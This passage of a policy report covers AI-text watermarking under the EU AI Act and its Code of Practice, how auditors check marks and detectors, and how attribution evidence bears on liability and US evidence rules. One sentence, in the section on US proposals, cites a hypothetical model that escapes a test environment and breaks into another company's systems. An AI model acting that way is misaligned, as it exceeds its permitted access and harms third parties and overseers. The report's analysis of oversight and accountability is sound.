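Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that AI generated or manipulated them. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The wording does not require the mark to identify the model, so a customer may not be able to use it to check whether a provider has substituted one model for another.

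The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, requires both a digitally signed record and an invisible watermark for images, audio, video and text inside files that can hold metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark for it.

Providers must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, even though detection may be less reliable than for very long text. Very short texts are exempt. The pharmacy's 400-token answer would therefore need a watermark, but a one-sentence warning about the same two medicines would not.

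Providers may also log their outputs, but logging can't replace a watermark. Forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in unmarked content, is also optional because the code's drafters didn't consider it mature enough. The code encourages providers to include their company's name, the AI system's name and the time in a file's signed record, and permits them to add the model's version number. A provider can therefore follow the code and leave no evidence of which version wrote a text.

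The code's rules on detectors are more useful to an auditor:

- Detection must be free, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use.
- A provider may keep its plain-text detector from the general public while such detectors remain unreliable, but must give access to verified experts, including regulators, journalists and independent researchers.
- Users can download a signed result that contains a hash of the text they submitted, the detector's identity and the time.
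- If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise older marks.

Because the result is signed, a provider can't later deny what its detector reported. But the auditor has to keep the text, since the provider must delete its copy straight after the test.

The code appeared on 10 June 2026, less than two months before the marking duties began on 2 August. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page says the AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

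Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to convince national authorities that its own measures are good enough.

The often-quoted figure of about 190 signatories overstates how many companies have promised to provide detectors. The code has one section for companies that provide AI systems, which contains the marking and detection duties, and another for companies that use these systems to publish deepfakes or certain texts. In September, the European Commission (2026) listed 95 signatories for the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and 192 for the other.

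### Auditing the marks

An auditor who can query a model and use its detector can measure how much of the output carries a mark. This is easier than judging a disputed text, because the auditor knows where every sample came from. For example, OpenAI's detection rate is about 95% for 400-token psychology passages. If an auditor generated 200 similar passages, the detector should find the mark in about 190. If OpenAI had left one passage in ten unmarked, the detector would find only about 171. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than six or seven, so the auditor would notice the shortfall.

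The same audit would work badly on code or mathematics, where a low count could mean that the provider had switched the watermark off or that the detector had missed it. Unmarked outputs also wouldn't always break the law. Article 50(2) exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, so a provider might argue that a corrected essay needed no mark. Puccetti (2026) points out in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* that the Act doesn't define an assistive purpose.

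China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, rely more on labels that people can see. Providers must add visible labels to AI-generated content in many situations and hidden labels to file metadata. The rules encourage digital watermarks but don't require them. An auditor can check a visible label without a key or a detector, but a user can easily delete it from copied text.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool. The requirement covers images, video and audio but not text, so it wouldn't help with the pharmacy's email.

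### How the Commission's study rates the methods

Puccetti's study, which the Commission published in May 2026, rates each way of marking or detecting AI text on five-point scales. These are some of the ratings, converted to numbers, with 5 as the best:

| Method | Detecting AI text | Short texts | Surviving edits | Resisting forgery | Working across providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
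| Signed metadata | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Logging | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Detectors for unmarked text | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

No method does well on everything, which supports the code's choice of two layers for files. But according to the study, combining the layers doesn't remove the weaknesses of either. Someone can strip the signed record from a file, change the meaning of the text and leave enough of the watermark for the altered version to pass as the provider's.

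The ratings are Puccetti's expert judgement, not the Commission's official view. Puccetti finished the manuscript in January, before OpenAI and Anthropic deployed their watermarks. The 4 for watermarks on short texts now looks high, because OpenAI's detector misses about a fifth of unedited 200-token psychology passages. The 5 for detecting metadata applies only if the metadata is still attached.

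Puccetti gives experiments more weight than theory, partly because a 2025 study by Harel-Canada and colleagues found that watermarks could in practice withstand the attack used in the impossibility proof in *Watermarks in the Sand*. The theorem still holds under its assumptions, but a real attacker may not meet them.

The study suggests watermarks for assistants tied to a particular product and signed metadata for sensitive material such as medical documents. The pharmacy's assistant fits both descriptions, so it should probably use both methods.

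Puccetti also proposes a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, that would check a text for a valid signed record and, if it found none, send the text to every participating provider's detector. Investigators wouldn't have to approach each company separately, but running many detectors makes a false positive more likely. If all 95 signatories of the providers' section had their own text watermark with a 1% false positive rate, an unmarked text would match at least one about 62% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because many signatories either don't produce text or use another company's model.

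### Can outsiders check what providers say?

Nemecek and colleagues argue that the main failure of watermarking so far is that nobody outside the AI companies can verify it. They collected the claims that users, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had made about text watermarks, and sorted them by what it would take to settle each one.

Outsiders can already check some claims. Anthropic said its mark adds no hidden characters, and anyone can inspect Claude's text character by character. Inspections so far support that claim. Other claims can't be tested without the provider's cooperation. To test whether the watermark makes Claude's answers worse, a researcher would need answers from the same model with the watermark on and off, and users can't turn it off. Nemecek and colleagues ran tests on open models, but those results are evidence about the general method, not the deployed product.

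The hardest claim to check is that the watermark contains nothing about the user, because no outside test can distinguish a shared key from a separate key for each customer. As a result, neither the provider nor its critics can prove whether the watermark is used to track people.

Someone wrongly flagged by a detector has a similar problem. The provider sets the threshold, decides who may use the detector and handles complaints, so the person can challenge the result only through the company that produced it.

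Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies:

1. Providers should release matched outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that returns a score.
2. They should disclose their settings, including how strong the watermark is and whether they switch it off for predictable text such as code.
3. Accredited auditors should examine how providers manage keys and detectors, and people should have an independent way to dispute a result.
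4. Everyone should test watermarks under the same protocol, with separate results for different languages and kinds of content.
5. Providers should agree on a common way to submit a text and receive a score with stated error rates.

Providers could adopt the first two on their own with fairly little effort. Matched outputs, for example, require little more than changing a setting. The other three need institutions that don't exist yet.

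The strongest objection is to detectors that return detailed scores. Milis and colleagues found that such scores made some watermarks much easier to forge, while yes-or-no answers barely helped forgers. Nemecek and colleagues allow for designs that give scores only to accredited parties, which seems the safer version of their proposal.

Nemecek and colleagues are a little too harsh in arguing that the EU's code provides none of the missing institutions. The code already entitles independent researchers to use detectors free of charge. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers may rely on their own documented tests, but national authorities can review those tests. If these authorities have the expertise and use their powers, they could become the independent check that Nemecek and colleagues want. Article 50(7) also lets the Commission adopt binding common rules if the code proves inadequate.

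### Evaluators inside the companies

Some external evaluators now work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. It is unclear whether any of these evaluators can examine watermark keys or run the text detectors.

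An evaluator who could see how Anthropic's servers choose their keys could determine whether customers share a key, and publish the answer without revealing any keys. With access to the detector's records, the same evaluator could also report the detector's actual false positive rate on human writing. Both companies can redact some confidential material from the evaluators' reports, so the terms would need to guarantee that these findings could be published.

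How much an auditor can learn therefore depends on access as well as on the method:

| Method | No access: only texts or saved records | Query access to the service | Inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Nothing, unless the provider runs its detector | With a detector, the share of outputs that test positive | How the provider assigns keys, sets thresholds and decides what to mark |
| Fingerprints and statistical tests | The closest match among known models | Whether answers differ from a reference; weak on 8-bit versions and small mixtures | Direct comparison of the weights with the advertised model's |
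| Attestation | Validity of a saved document | Which program and weights answered, if the provider attests both | Whether the attested weights belong to the advertised product |
| Signed records | Who vouched for a saved file or reply | Whether the service signs every reply | Whether the records match what actually ran |
| Proofs and recomputation | Validity of a saved proof; a rerun if the model is open and the inputs survive | Spot checks, if the provider supplies proofs or the model is open | Reruns of a closed model |

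## What liability claims can rely on

An auditor can repeat a test until the result is clear, but the pharmacy's customer has only one answer and one injury to work from. To win compensation, the customer has to prove that a particular system produced the answer, that the answer caused the harm, and that a particular company or person is legally responsible.

Attribution methods do very little to prove causation. Medical evidence has to show that the two medicines made the customer ill, and other evidence has to show that the customer took them because of the answer. A dated, signed record would at least show whether the AI gave the answer before the customer took the tablets.

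A claimant sometimes doesn't need to identify the model that produced an output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The passenger had a screenshot, and an airline employee had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, so nobody had to find out what software had written the words.

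The pharmacy denies that its assistant wrote the answer, so the customer has more to prove. It may be enough to show that the assistant wrote it, without identifying the exact model. The model would matter more if the pharmacy then tried to recover its losses from the software firm or the provider.

A watermark that holds no information about users can trace text only to the company that supplied the model. Claude's watermark would look the same whether the text came from this pharmacy's assistant, another company's assistant or the customer's own account. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that a company that builds a vendor's model into its own branded chatbot is very likely the chatbot's "provider" under the EU AI Act. A court may therefore learn more about who is responsible from the name on the assistant than from any test of the text.

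| Evidence | Did the assistant write these words? | Which model was it? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the text | Shows only that the provider's model was probably involved | Usually the company, not the version | No help beyond the provider's name |
| Style of the text | Weak support | The closest match on a list | No help |
| Questions put to the live assistant | No help | The likely model today | No help |
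| Signed reply | Yes, if the copy matches | The model that the signer names | Shows who vouched for the reply |
| Attestation of the reply and weights | Yes, if it also identifies the assistant | Yes, by its hash | No help by itself |
| Logs | Yes, if complete and honest | The model recorded | The account that made the request |
| Contracts, branding and instructions | No help | The model that the firm paid for | Usually the main evidence |

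### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses like the airline passenger's.

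Liability can fall on the developer of a product, on a company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product, and on the maker of a defective component. The customer might therefore have a claim against the pharmacy, the software firm and the provider.

The defendants would probably reply that bad advice isn't a defective product. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar claim under the previous directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and the court held that this didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The customer could answer that the defective product is the software that generated the advice. This seems the better argument, since it would be odd for the directive to cover AI systems but exclude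 those that output only text, though a court will have to settle it.

The parties could also dispute which directive applies. If the assistant was in service before the deadline, the older directive would normally apply. But the new one treats a substantially modified product as new, and replacing the model behind an assistant might count as a substantial modification. Evidence of which version answered, and when, could then determine which directive governs the claim.

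A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protects trade secrets. Defendants have a similar right, so the pharmacy could ask for the customer's chatbot history.

A court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

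As worded, the presumptions concern whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the damage. The customer still has to show that the answer came from the assistant.

### How disclosure changes the value of outside detection

Outside detection may therefore be most useful at the start of a claim. A positive watermark test, together with the customer's account and proof of a visit to the pharmacy's website, could make the claim plausible enough for a disclosure order, even if this evidence would be too weak to win the case. The court could then order a search of the assistant's logs for that week.

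If the search finds the answer, the watermark adds almost nothing. If it finds no match but the email carries the provider's mark, the log may be incomplete, the text may have come from another service that uses the same provider, or the customer may have asked the provider's own chatbot to rewrite something. The customer's chat history might show which of these happened, but another test of the text would not.

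In November 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversation logs, with identifying details removed, for their copyright case. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Such a sample can show what a model tends to produce, but a claim like the pharmacy customer's depends on linking one specific conversation to the assistant.

That conversation may no longer exist. In the copyright case, the court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A customer who realises months later that an answer caused an illness may be too late for such an order to help. The EU directive penalises a defendant for withholding evidence it has, but a company that never kept the log may have nothing to disclose. It could then avoid the presumption that applies to withheld evidence, although not necessarily the one that applies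 when a claim is excessively difficult to prove.

### Proposals in the United States

In November 2026, three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements for the most advanced models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, says that states could set stricter requirements and that violations would carry civil penalties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

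This liability clause seems to suit a bad answer in a chat less well than Jacobs's example of a model that escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's systems. The pharmacy's customer was using the assistant, so a court might not consider the customer a third party. To show that an action was unintended, a claimant would also need the model's instructions and a record of what it did, and a text watermark would be of little help.

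Other proposals would make it easier to sue developers. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them. A 2025 Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. The advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state law that would let victims of catastrophic harm recover damages without proving negligence or a defect.

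A claimant who doesn't have to prove fault still has to prove whose model caused the damage. This proof may matter even more in such cases, because a developer that can't defend itself by showing it was careful has more reason to argue that another company's model was responsible.

### What a known error rate is worth in court

Rule 702 governs expert evidence in US federal courts. The party offering the evidence must show that, more likely than not, it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors a judge may consider, including whether anyone has tested and reviewed the method, what standards control its use, whether experts generally accept it, and its known or potential error rate.

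No error rate, however low, requires a judge to admit a method. A rate measured on unedited psychology passages may also be a poor guide to the rate on a customer's edited email. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, drafted guidance for AI evidence that addresses this problem. Judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators can use it, what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the result.

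With a watermark test, the provider can calculate how often unrelated text would match the key. But the test is harder to check independently, because the pharmacy's expert couldn't repeat it without the provider's help. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* notes that it is uncertain how much weight courts should give the result. The expert would also need error rates for the scheme in use. The article explains watermarking as a preference for one of two groups of words, known as red and green lists, but Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, so an error rate for those lists wouldn't apply.

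Both sides' experts can usually repeat a style classifier's test, but they may struggle to find a relevant error rate. Sun and colleagues measured 97.1% accuracy on unedited answers from five known models. A judge in the pharmacy case would need to know how often the method picks the wrong source from one edited email when the true source may not be among the candidates. Methods that query a live model have clearer error rates, such as Bruckner's 7.3%, but they don't test the email.

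Chance errors are negligible for signatures and attestations, so the parties would argue about who controlled the keys, what the signed data included and whether the copy matches that data. Recomputation is more prone to chance errors than either, but less so than watermarks and behavioural fingerprints, and a court would need the false positive rate at the threshold the expert used.

The authenticity of signed records and logs is a separate question, with a lower standard of proof in US courts. Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate computer output with a certificate instead of a live witness, but the Advisory Committee stresses that a certificate doesn't show the output is reliable. A party can also authenticate output under Rule 901(b)(9), with evidence that the process behind it produces accurate results. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*,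 a memo by the committee's reporter warned that abolishing this rule could make it harder to authenticate simple machine-generated evidence.

### The unfinished rules on AI evidence

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI. It might not apply when someone without expertise runs a program and reports the result, for example if the pharmacy's manager pasted the email into a detector and brought the printout to court.

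Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding the printout to the same standards as expert testimony. The first draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which many commentators thought was too broad. The Advisory Committee's revision of May 2026 covers only AI, requires advance notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system works. In exceptional cases, a party could instead rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

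The revised draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A style classifier would almost certainly qualify, but a hash comparison probably wouldn't. Whether a watermark detector qualifies is debatable, because it does little more than add up scores, but its result may be a statement about who probably wrote the text.

Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes objections to the original proposal. Trial lawyers feared it would make ordinary evidence, such as surveillance footage, harder to use. Others worried about the cost of experts for people with little money, and the Justice Department thought Rule 702 was sufficient. The cost objection seems particularly strong in a case like the pharmacy customer's, where expert fees could exceed the compensation.

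Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, proposes a different solution in an article summarised by Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which of them to admit. The Advisory Committee considers hearsay a poor fit, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

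None of this is law. The committee that oversees the rules took no action on Rule 707 in June 2026. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the Advisory Committee planned an autumn conference on the draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

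The Advisory Committee is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) for evidence that AI may have fabricated. A party alleging fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the allegation. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee sees little need for the rule yet. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced such a challenge.

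Under that draft, the pharmacy couldn't demand an inquiry just by pointing out that any chatbot could have written the email. If the assistant ran on an OpenAI model and the email carried Claude's mark, the pharmacy would have a better case, though the customer might have asked Claude to tidy up a genuine answer from the assistant. Courts already restrict vague suggestions of forgery. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case.

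### A detector's result in court

Court decisions on AI detectors are still rare. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says that the few reported decisions on AI-generated evidence in general show uncertainty about how existing rules apply. One of the clearest examples is *Harris v. Adams* (2024), in which the parents of a Massachusetts high school student challenged his punishment for using AI in a history project. Turnitin's software had flagged the work as AI-generated. His teacher then checked the document's revision history and found that he had spent about 52 minutes in it, while other students had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that didn't exist.

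The federal court refused to order the school to change the student's grade while the case continued. It found the school had good reason to conclude that he had copied text from an AI tool. This was a preliminary ruling about school discipline, so it didn't decide whether Turnitin's result would meet Rule 702. The revision history and false citations also made the software's reliability less important.

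The outcome could be different for someone accused on a detector's result alone. In an article for CEPA, a policy research organisation, Bologa warns that employers, publishers and recruiters may treat a watermark as proof that a person didn't do the work. A writer who keeps drafts and notes would have a good answer to such an accusation. ArentFox Schiff advises people who use AI in creative work to document how they used it.

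### Should high-risk systems have to sign their answers?

Lawmakers could require AI systems that give medical advice or make other high-stakes decisions to produce a signed record of every answer. The record could include the time, the model's version, and hashes of the request, the hidden instructions and the reply. The customer would then have evidence without needing to persuade a court to order disclosure.

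The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to keep those logs for at least six months, but it doesn't require anyone to sign them. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was liable. A provider could therefore follow the logging rule and still delete the most important evidence years before the claim. A customer who held a signed copy of the logs would still have that evidence.

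Careful companies could benefit too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability. If the pharmacy's assistant had given a correct warning and the customer had deleted the word "not" from it, a signed record could quickly clear the pharmacy.

Privacy is a serious objection, as it is to storing replies for later searches. The service could give the full record to the customer and keep only a hash, but a customer who lost the record would then have little evidence. Even a hash can leak information, since someone who guesses a short reply can hash the guess and check whether it matches. Including a secret random value in each record before hashing it would largely prevent this.

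The cost depends on what the law requires. For plain signatures, the main expense would be managing keys and storing records. Requiring attestation or a cryptographic proof for every reply would cost far more.

Open models are harder to cover because whoever runs one can remove the signing software. The law could still require a business to sign outputs when it uses an open model in a high-risk service. That would cover a pharmacy's AI assistant, but not a model that someone runs privately at home.

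Criminals wouldn't comply either. A fraudster who runs an unsigned model won't attach a signed record to a fake medical leaflet, and the lack of one won't identify the fraudster. This is a strong objection to using signed records to catch criminals, but a weaker objection to using them in liability claims, which are mostly against identifiable businesses with customers and money to lose. A court can penalise such a business for failing to keep a record that the law required.
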